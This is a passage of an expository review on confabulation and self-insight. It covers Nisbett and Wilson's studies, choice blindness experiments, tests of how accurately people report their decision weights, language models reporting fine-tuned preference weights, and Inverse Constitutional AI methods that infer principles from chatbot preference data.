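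## The view that stated reasons are often made up after the choice

Many psychologists doubt that the reasons people give for a choice describe what caused it. A juror who awarded custody to Parent B might say at once, when asked why, that B was closer to the child. If she came up with that reason only when asked, an analyst who can't recover it from her choices has missed little about why she made them.

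### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case that people often make up reasons for their choices afterward. In one study, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

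Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked them to explain their choice. When asked directly whether position had made a difference, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried look at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit, sheerness and weave seem like better reasons to prefer a pair of stockings than its position on a table. But the pairs had the same knit, so a difference in knit could not have determined the choice.

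People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected students, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have increased the impact on them too.

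### Explaining yourself as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering how they made it. These judgments rely on theories that people mostly share with others in their culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

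If this is right, an outsider who knows only the outline of a decision should explain it as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a job application to a crisis centre. Different versions of the file included or left out four facts about the applicant: that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant, and the researchers compared ratings across the versions to work out how much each of the five factors had mattered on average. The women also said how each factor had affected their ratings, while observers who never saw the file estimated how such factors would affect their own judgement.

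| Rating | Correlation between readers' and observers' accounts | Correlation between readers' accounts and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. A report can therefore be right without coming from introspection. Most people believe that good academic results are a sign of intelligence, so a reader who says they raised her rating is probably right, even if she has no memory of weighing them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

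This is a problem for anyone who checks inferred criteria against stated reasons. Suppose an analyst infers that the student chose Brown for its small classes, and she agrees. If both rely on the common belief that students like small classes, her agreement adds little to his evidence.

The low correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few pairs, a measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averages can also hide what individuals know about themselves. If the spilled coffee charmed some women and annoyed others, and each reported her own reaction correctly, their average report could still resemble an outsider's guess.

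### Whether position counts as a reason

The stocking study has a different weakness. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the shoppers were used to looking around before they decided, and so passed over the stockings they saw first. A shopper who worked from left to right might have felt that the last pair was the sheerest. The order would then have caused her impression, but the impression would still have been her reason for choosing that pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptics are wrong to expect introspection to reveal what caused a decision process, because its proper object is the process itself.

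The shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly, even though they were wrong about the stockings, if an operative reason is only what a person took to favour the choice. But if operative reasons also include influences like the smell of baking bread, the shoppers missed an important one, which was the position of the stockings. An analyst with a record of their choices and each pair's position would have found this influence without interviewing anyone.

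Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said they had picked the situations in their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. But their own predictions about which factors would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. That fits their theory that everyone relies on much the same assumptions, but it doesn't make the situations a fair sample of everyday decisions.

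The four-to-one ratio also describes the shoppers only as a group. Some of them might have chosen the same pair wherever it was placed, so the ratio can't show that any particular person's explanation was false.

### Reasons for choosing the wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when individuals give false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

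People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they later said they had noticed. For most of the others, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and colleagues called this "choice blindness".

Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence without knowing which ones followed a swap. Explanations for swapped photographs scored about the same on all three as those for real choices, and were about as long. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of explanations. Some people gave a reason that can't have been behind their original choice, because it was a feature that only the swapped-in face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair.

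Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of these results, in which people normally make up their reasons and a claim that an explanation is truthful needs evidence. But made-up and truthful explanations can sound alike. A mistaken witness can sound as sure as an accurate one, and we don't conclude that all witnesses are mistaken. Some participants also gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman. They seem to have kept their real reason even though they didn't object to the photograph.

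*Aligning to Illusions* repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers, and 200 times the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed 9% of the swaps. One person chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. As with the photographs, some justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one.

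The paper treats unnoticed swaps as corrupted training data, but ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's answers. The participants' choices before the swap may have been sound. The experiment is better evidence that developers should be careful with explanations they collect after a choice.

### Whether people really fail to notice

Someone who says nothing about a swap may still have seen it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in all. Afterwards, they told people about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. People identified 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't reported at the time, or about 66%.

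That average combines two versions with very different results. People identified 83% of unreported swaps (115 of 138) with colour photographs, but only 29% (20 of 68) with black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original experiment. Some of these correct identifications may have been guesses, since people also picked out pairs that the researchers hadn't swapped.

Some participants said they kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others because they assumed the wrong picture was part of the experiment. Ten people in the colour version reported no swaps at the time, and eight of them later said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because their explanations weren't sincere.

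Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. On average, pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when people didn't mention the swap. In the version with faces, this happened even with swaps that people neither reported nor later identified. People may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted without their being aware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely, but the pupil measurements alone can't rule it out.

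Objecting may be even harder when the experimenter is sitting across the table, because it means accusing them of a mistake or a trick. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that participants weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use card tricks.

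*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have replicated the basic effect in various domains. But how often people notice the swaps varies widely. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people noticed them less often with sad faces than with neutral ones, while *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people noticed them much more often when they had to identify someone.

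| What people were judging | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported or identified at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, in the 2005 experiment | 13% | At most 26% |
| Neutral faces | Not given separately | 34% |
| Sad faces | Not given separately | 18% |
| Someone's identity | 19% | 61% |
| Black-and-white faces, on a computer | 60% | 72% |
| Colour photographs, on a computer | 56% | 92% |

The number of swaps partly explains the high rates in the last two rows. Each person saw eight, and people became more likely to report a swap as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 people in the colour version reported the first swap at the time, though 31 identified it afterwards.

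### Close choices and strong opinions

People may also accept a swap because they don't much mind which option they get. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent group had judged the two photographs in each pair of the 2005 experiment equally attractive. Johansson and colleagues found that people were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked very different. This doesn't rule out indifference, because two faces can look different and still be equally attractive.

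Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in their choice. They also cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and noticed about 85% of swaps. The annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* may have found many of their choices difficult, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

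The results for political opinions are harder to explain in this way. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed Swedish voters before a general election on issues that divided the left and right. An experimenter secretly altered the voters' answers to put them in the opposite camp, then asked them to explain their views. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

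*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes the study in more detail, with slightly different preliminary figures. Someone who wanted a higher petrol tax might find their form marked in favour of a lower one. People often gave elaborate arguments for the altered answer. Those who noticed a change nearly always assumed that they had misunderstood the question the first time. When asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched sides and another 22% had gone from firmly supporting one side to being undecided.

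Not every study has found this effect on votes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't report a change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback about survey answers could make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". So people will sometimes defend political views they never expressed, but it is less clear that doing so changes their vote.

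### When a false choice changes the next one

Even a brief change in preferences matters to an analyst watching a series of choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with 40 people, then had them choose from the same pairs again without any swaps. People chose the same face 93.3% of the time for pairs that had not been swapped in the first round, but only 56.6% of the time for pairs that had.

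When people hadn't noticed the swap, they chose their original face again 43.8% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. This may partly reflect weaker preferences among the people who missed the swaps. The 56.6% figure doesn't have that problem, because it includes the swaps that people noticed. At the end of the experiment, people rated the faces one at a time on a ten-point scale. The faces they had first rejected averaged 5.2 if the pair had been swapped and 4.6 if it hadn't.

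The 93.3% figure also helps answer the objection about close choices. People with no preference between two faces would pick the same one twice only about half the time, unless they remembered their first choice and stuck to it. So most people in this experiment probably did prefer one face, yet they still missed about two-thirds of the swaps.

Psychologists had long claimed that people come to like an option more because they chose it. In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that the usual experiments couldn't establish this. Those experiments compared people's ratings before and after a choice, but ratings are noisy, and the choice may reveal which option the person already liked better. The swap experiment largely avoids this problem, because people's preferences moved towards the option they had rejected. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects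 them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

An invented reason might therefore become a real one. A man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair, when he actually chose a blonde, might start to prefer dark hair. The experiment can't show whether giving that reason changed his preference or whether believing he had chosen her was enough. Either way, an analyst who used only his later choices might correctly infer that he liked dark hair, but wrongly assume that this had also been his reason the first time.

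### What a swap can't reveal

Suppose a woman is shown photographs of two faces and chooses one because of its smile. The experimenter then hands her the other photograph. She doesn't notice the swap and says she chose this face for the earrings. Her explanation is false, but she had a real reason for her choice and might have given it if asked before the swap. Her failure to notice the swap doesn't show that the smile had no effect on her choice.

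For the same reason, these experiments can't measure how often people's ordinary explanations are false. One group might explain 90% of their everyday choices correctly and another only 10%. If people in both groups respond to an unnoticed swap by looking for something to like about the photograph in their hand, the experiment will give the same results for both.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people would often be right about their reasons, especially when the true cause was obvious and plausible. Someone who is hit by a stranger, for example, will know why he dislikes the stranger. The experiments with stockings and photographs show that people can sincerely and confidently give a reason that played no part in their choice, but they don't show how often this happens. To find that out, researchers would have to compare what people say with what influenced them across many ordinary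 decisions.

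## How accurately people report the criteria they use

To compare what people say with what influenced them, psychologists typically ask someone to make many choices, fit attribute weights to those choices, and then ask the person how much each attribute mattered. They call the agreement between the reported and fitted weights self-insight. Suppose the weights fitted to a woman's choices between flats are 0.6 for size, 0.3 for light and 0.1 for the kitchen. If she reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she seems to know her criteria well. If she says the kitchen mattered most, either she is wrong about what mattered to her or the fitted weights are wrong.

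When Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in 1971, they found only weak agreement between the weights people said they gave to different criteria and the weights fitted to their judgements. Reilly and Doherty later showed people several sets of weights, including one fitted to their own judgements, and found that people could pick out their own. People may therefore know more about their criteria than they can put into numbers.

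Recognition tests have problems too. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also contained other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted to their prescribing. A doctor who fails to recognise her fitted policy may therefore know how she prescribes but find the policies hard to tell apart.

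### A hundred choices between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger agreement, based on five studies of 1,144 people in total. In two of the studies, people chose which home they would rent from each of 100 pairs. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films with ratings for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to describe it later.

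Most older studies assumed that everyone weighs every attribute and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. Someone might decide by a single attribute, count a few attributes equally and ignore the rest, or notice only which home is bigger, so that an extra 400 square feet counts no more than an extra 10. Some shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation. From each person's choices, the researchers estimated the probability of each method, penalizing the more flexible ones. Only 40% of people seemed to use the full calculation.

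Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also reported whether they had used each shortcut.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
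| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who described their method fully correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the two home studies decided by a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation. But people who used several attributes did nearly as well. The correlations also stayed fairly high when the researchers looked only at the three attributes that mattered most to each person, so people knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

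People were worse at describing their method. In every study, more than half got at least one shortcut wrong, although they did better than the 17% expected from guessing. So someone may know that size mattered more than light without knowing how she combined the two.

The results for weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three people chose. They also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

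### Comparing choosers with observers

A high correlation doesn't show that people introspected, because they might have worked out their weights from general knowledge or from watching themselves choose. In their last two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore compared choosers with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had. Each of 421 observers watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. The observers earned more for more accurate answers, but the choosers did not.

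The choosers still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Unlike the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study of job applications, these observers fell behind, even though they saw everything the chooser saw, including the choices.

The choosers may have relied on private knowledge rather than introspection. Someone from Manhattan might know from experience that she gives up space for a good location, and report that without noticing how she chose in the experiment. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. But they accept that neither result rules out this explanation.

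The gap arose because the observers couldn't do the statistics in their heads. The choices contained enough information to find the weights, since the fitted weights came from those same choices. A computer could do the statistics, at least well enough to agree with many of the choosers. This is good evidence for the optimists about choice data, though only for a task in which the researchers controlled the options and knew all the attributes.

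These conditions also made accurate reports easier. The table named every attribute that was supposed to matter, and people had no reason to be embarrassed about caring about traffic or kitchens. None of the nine attributes was an influence people might fail to notice, like where a pair of stockings was placed. The homes appeared side by side, so position could have affected choices, but the researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Although this was a sensible way to remove careless participants, it means we can learn little from the results about whether people notice such influences.

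Accuracy also varied between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues couldn't explain most of the variation. Measures of attention, reasoning ability and how introspective people considered themselves didn't reliably predict accuracy. An analyst therefore can't tell whose reports to trust by asking people how introspective they are.

### Lower scores from shorter tests

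Other recent tests have found much weaker agreement. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) introduced a method called Knowledge of Weights. People choose 14 times among three options with six attributes, then divide 100% among the attributes according to how much each one counted. The weights people reported correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at an average of about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for pop songs.

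*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found similar results for high schools, with average correlations ranging from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high-school-age children did no better than a general sample. The researchers concluded that people did not know how much weight they had placed on the schools' attributes.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who compared each person's nine reported weights with the same person's nine fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who reported the most weight on it also had the highest fitted weight. Three imaginary home buyers show how much this can matter:

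| Buyer | Fitted weights on price, size and light | Reported weights on price, size and light |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60%, 30%, 10% | 70%, 20%, 10% |
| Beth | 65%, 25%, 10% | 65%, 25%, 10% |
| Carol | 70%, 20%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |

The buyers' self-insight is excellent by the first measure, with correlations of 0.97, 1 and 0.97, but very poor by the second, with correlations of −1 for both price and size. Carol cares most about price but reports the lowest weight on it, while Ann cares least about it but reports the highest. The buyers all know that price matters more than light, which they could have guessed from what most buyers want, but they don't know how they differ from one another. The second measure is therefore the stricter test of what people know about themselves in particular. The first can show this kind of self-knowledge only if the buyers are compared with observers.

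Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. To see how much this lowered the scores, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose as their stated weights implied. With exact estimates, these simulated people would have scored 1, but they averaged only 0.59 to 0.65 for homes, jobs, colleges and partners. Among these four topics, real people scored reliably lower only for homes. For schools, however, the simulated people averaged 0.77 to 0.79, while real people in the same three studies averaged 0.48 to 0.54. Rough estimates can't explain that gap, so people's reports seemed to differ from the weights they used, if those weights were fixed.

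Cash and Oppenheimer also had 239 people repeat the test for homes a day or two later. The reported weights had an average correlation of 0.76 between the two sessions. The fitted weights, which were the standard for judging those reports, were less stable, with an average correlation of 0.47. Much of the difference seems to come from people choosing inconsistently, since simulated people who kept to their first-day preferences reached 0.75.

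Weights fitted to choices in the first session predicted 84% of the held-out choices in the second, and stated weights predicted 82%. Guessing would have given 33%. The predictions from stated weights also relied on choice data, because the researchers used people's choices to work out which levels of each attribute they preferred. But when there are only 14 choices to learn from, asking people how much each attribute matters could predict which home they would pick next almost as well as fitting the weights.

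The least favourable recent result comes from an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026). Farber asked 471 people to make 27 choices, each between two foods with nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random ranking.

This measure is harsh because it gives no credit for a near miss. Someone with almost equal weights on taste and price could rank them in the wrong order and fail, even if she knew that both mattered much more than the other seven attributes. Twenty-seven choices are also very few for separating nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring each person's weights accurately required a large number. Farber could not match 53.8% of participants to any systematic strategy, so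 many of them may not have had a clear top attribute. The result may show that people know little about how they choose food, or that the test could not measure how they chose it.

### When a truthful report scores as wrong

All these tests compare people's reports with weights inferred from their choices, so it is circular to use them to check whether choice data can recover people's reasons. If the reported and inferred weights disagree, the person or the model may be wrong, and the disagreement alone can't show which.

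Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares only about light, with a weight of 1, and says so. In the pairs she sees, the differences in size and light each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model to 100 of her choices. With so strong a correlation, his estimate of the difference between the two weights has a standard error of about 1.4:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{size}} - \hat{w}_{\text{light}} \approx -1 \pm 1.4$$

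The true difference is −1, since her weights are 0 on size and 1 on light. But with so large an error, the estimate will be above zero about 24% of the time. In those cases the analyst will conclude that she cares more about size and score her truthful report as wrong. He would score her as right if she falsely said that she cared most about size. If size and light were uncorrelated, he would put them in the wrong order only about 0.2% of the time.

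Researchers can avoid much of this problem by varying the attributes independently, as Cash and Oppenheimer did for homes. This is harder with real films, because a film with a good plot probably tends to have good dialogue too. That may partly explain why the correlation for films in Morris and colleagues' studies was only 0.57. The task was also harder for films because far fewer people chose them by a single attribute.

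Even a perfectly balanced design can't account for reasons missing from the list. If the woman picks bright flats only because she expects them to be quiet, her choices will fit a high weight on light. If the researcher asks how much she cared about light for its own sake, she will get a low accuracy score for truthfully answering "not at all".

Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. But these choosers all used strategies that the model covered. Real people may choose in ways it doesn't cover, such as changing their weights halfway through or accepting a small house only if it has a big garden. Morris and colleagues argue that these mismatches add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than the study measured.

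That is plausible for random errors, but parts of the analysis could raise the scores. The researchers combined each person's three kinds of answer using the same procedure as for the fitted weights. This appears to give the most influence to the answer matching the decision method that best fits the person's choices. If someone chose by size alone but rated size 80 and light 40, the 40 might lower her score only slightly, because her single-attribute answer, "size", would count most. Morris and colleagues report similar results with other ways of analysing the weights, so this probably didn't create the agreement, but the reports were not scored entirely independently of the choices.

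High agreement between a person's report and a model of her choices is more informative than low agreement, because a poor model can easily make a truthful report look false but is unlikely to match a report closely by accident. If her report is also closer to the model than an observer's guess is, the model and the report probably both reflect something about how she chose. The results of Morris and colleagues are therefore more informative than a near-chance score in a short test.

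Cash and Oppenheimer looked for a standard other than people's choices by having 220 people choose among descriptions of three real songs and then listen to the songs. Only 40% had chosen the song they enjoyed most. Among the rest, those whose reported weights were closer to their fitted weights tended to lose less enjoyment through their choice. This is weak evidence that agreement between the two sets of weights reflects useful knowledge of one's own tastes, because the correlation was only 0.22 and the researchers hadn't planned to limit the analysis to this group.

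### Language models with known weights

Researchers could avoid much of the circularity if they knew the weights before anyone chose. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each buying something different. Macbeth, for example, was looking for a condo. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, then used them to work out which option the character would choose in each of 50 pairs.

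The researchers trained the models on these 5,000 choices without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices for the same characters, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented weights and weights fitted to the trained model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
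| Fitted weights and reports from the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and reports from the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Macbeth's weights were random, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models couldn't have guessed his weights by common sense. The original models' reports were close to useless, which confirms this. Common sense is very hard to rule out when people report their own criteria. The models also couldn't have looked back at their new choices, because they made them in other conversations. So a system can report its weights fairly accurately without relying on common sense or observing its own choices, the two explanations that psychologists have to worry about most.

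Further training improved the reports even for characters whose weights it hadn't included. It also helped with 100 new characters for whom the researchers had not invented preferences, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would want. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

But the models hadn't perfectly learned the invented weights behind their training examples, so Plunkett and colleagues still scored the reports against weights fitted to the models' choices. The high correlations in the first row of the table show that the fitted weights were close to the invented ones, which makes them a much safer standard than fitted weights are for people. The correlations don't show that the models chose by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results, as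 the formula for the characters did.

The experiment also can't show that the models introspected. Someone who had read 50 of Macbeth's choices could report that he likes low ceilings without knowing anything about how she makes her own choices. The models had seen those choices in training, and may have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes while learning to choose for him. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspected.

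None of this shows how accurately people report their criteria. Nobody can give a person random weights for ceilings and natural light and be sure that she is using them. People's tastes also come from years of experience and from a culture that supplies ready explanations for them, and people may want to hide some of their reasons. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' scores are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for homes. But the similarity means little, because the score for the models pools the weights of many characters, while the score for people averages each person's separate correlation.

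Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people choose, since other experiments have shown that such cues can influence choices of this kind. Researchers would know what they had changed, and people would have no obvious theory about its effect. If people could still describe how their way of choosing had changed, general knowledge would be a poor explanation for their accuracy.

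## Can language models write down the criteria behind a set of preferences?

Researchers have to decide which attributes to include before they can fit weights to choices between homes. Nobody has a full list of the properties that might make someone prefer one chatbot answer to another. A language model can read both answers and suggest some of these properties, so researchers have begun using models to turn sets of unexplained choices into short lists of principles.

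### From choices to principles

In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write a constitution and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start with the judgements and look for the list, of at most *n* principles, that best enables a language model to reproduce them. Their method, ICAI for short, has five steps:

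1. A language model reads two answers, learns which one a person chose, and suggests several rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The program picks one rule at random from each group and discards the rest.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the rule as irrelevant.
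5. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, along with rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

The researchers then give the list to a language model, show it pairs of answers without the person's choices, and count how often it picks the same answer as the person.

In the first step, the model is much like someone in a choice-blindness experiment, because it has to justify a choice it didn't make. It will find a rule whichever answer the researchers present as the winner. The fourth and fifth steps guard against this by requiring a rule to work on other pairs too. When Findeis and colleagues selected rules at random instead of using these steps, agreement in one test fell from 87% to 52%, about what guessing would give.

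### Choices that followed known rules

That test was one of three in which the researchers had invented the rules and so knew them. Each used 30 choices based on three rules. The first set of choices reflected tastes, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed all the choices in the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the lists and applied them.

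| Rules behind the choices | Agreement without a list | Agreement with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |

The lists clearly gave the model information about the first and third sets that it didn't already have. In the second set, the model already favored the right answers without a list, and adding one made its choices slightly less accurate. But Findeis and colleagues tested each list on the same 30 pairs they had used to write it, so these figures don't show how well the lists would predict new choices.

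The lists also contained criteria that weren't in the original rules. The best list for matters of taste, which reproduced 97% of the choices, mentioned cats and lemon ice cream, but also the "calming and versatile nature of blue". (The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but the choices probably favoured blue, because otherwise this list would have failed on most of the colour pairs, which were a third of the total.) The worst list, at 73%, included a rule for picking "a tangy treat" and another about stability and confidence in clothing. These look like by-products of the preferences for lemon and blue. The original rules give no preference between lime sorbet and vanilla, but the tangy rule favours the lime.

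### Choices made by people

Findeis and colleagues used human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of chatbot answers. GPT-4o wrote lists of criteria from 65 of the majority choices and applied them to 65 others. It agreed with people 68% of the time with a list and 73% when it picked the better answer without one. The list didn't help because GPT-4o's choices without it were already close to people's.

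To test whether the lists could change GPT-4o's answers, the researchers reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. Its unaided choices, when reversed, matched 72%, so a single instruction to pick the worse answer would have achieved as much as a list. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles may be enough to bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then picks worse answers even where none of the principles apply.

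Two models from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, each scored about 59% with the most successful of these reversed lists, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. So the wording carried over to other models, with some loss.

Lists based on so few choices can also be unstable. Two of the lists for the original AlpacaEval choices, including the most accurate one, began with a rule to select the response that "includes redundant information". In a later check on all 648 pairs, GPT-4o mini judged that a nearly identical rule applied to only about 47, and the rule was right for about 21 of those.

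Findeis and colleagues say they can't claim that a list reconstructs anyone's true reasoning, and their software displays a warning to that effect. They defend the lists mainly as a way to find problems in training data. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of choices by members of the public, a rule favouring overly long answers applied to nearly all the pairs and matched the human choice in 57% of those. A reward model trained on those choices might learn to prefer long answers for their length, even if nobody who made the choices did.

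### When principles conflict

Clifford, Findeis and colleagues divide the process into three roles. The discoverer is a language model that proposes principles. The annotator is a language model that applies each principle to a pair of answers and votes for one of them or neither. The executor turns the principles into a final choice. It can be a language model that reads the whole list, or a simple rule for counting the annotator's votes.

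The choice of executor can decide the outcome. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator. Answer A is correct but long. Answer B is short and has neat bullet points, but gets a step wrong. The list has three principles, and each has a record on earlier choices:

| Principle | Accuracy on earlier choices | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the correct answer | 75% | A |
| Prefer the shorter answer | 62% | B |
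| Prefer the answer with bullet points | 60% | B |

A majority vote picks B by two to one. A priority vote, which follows the applicable principle with the best record, picks A. An analyst could also weight each vote by the logarithm of the principle's odds of being right, which is correct if the principles make mistakes independently and A and B start out equally likely to win. A then gets ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and B gets 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90, so A wins narrowly. If the length principle had been right 70% of the time instead of 62%, B would have won.

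Two people could therefore hold all three principles and still choose differently, because one rejects any option with a mistake and the other picks the option with more advantages. In Dietrich and List's terms, a constitution lists the properties that motivate a person but not how she ranks combinations of them.

### How well the lists work

Clifford and colleagues tested six language models on choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers selected 30 principles and compared several executors on held-out choices.

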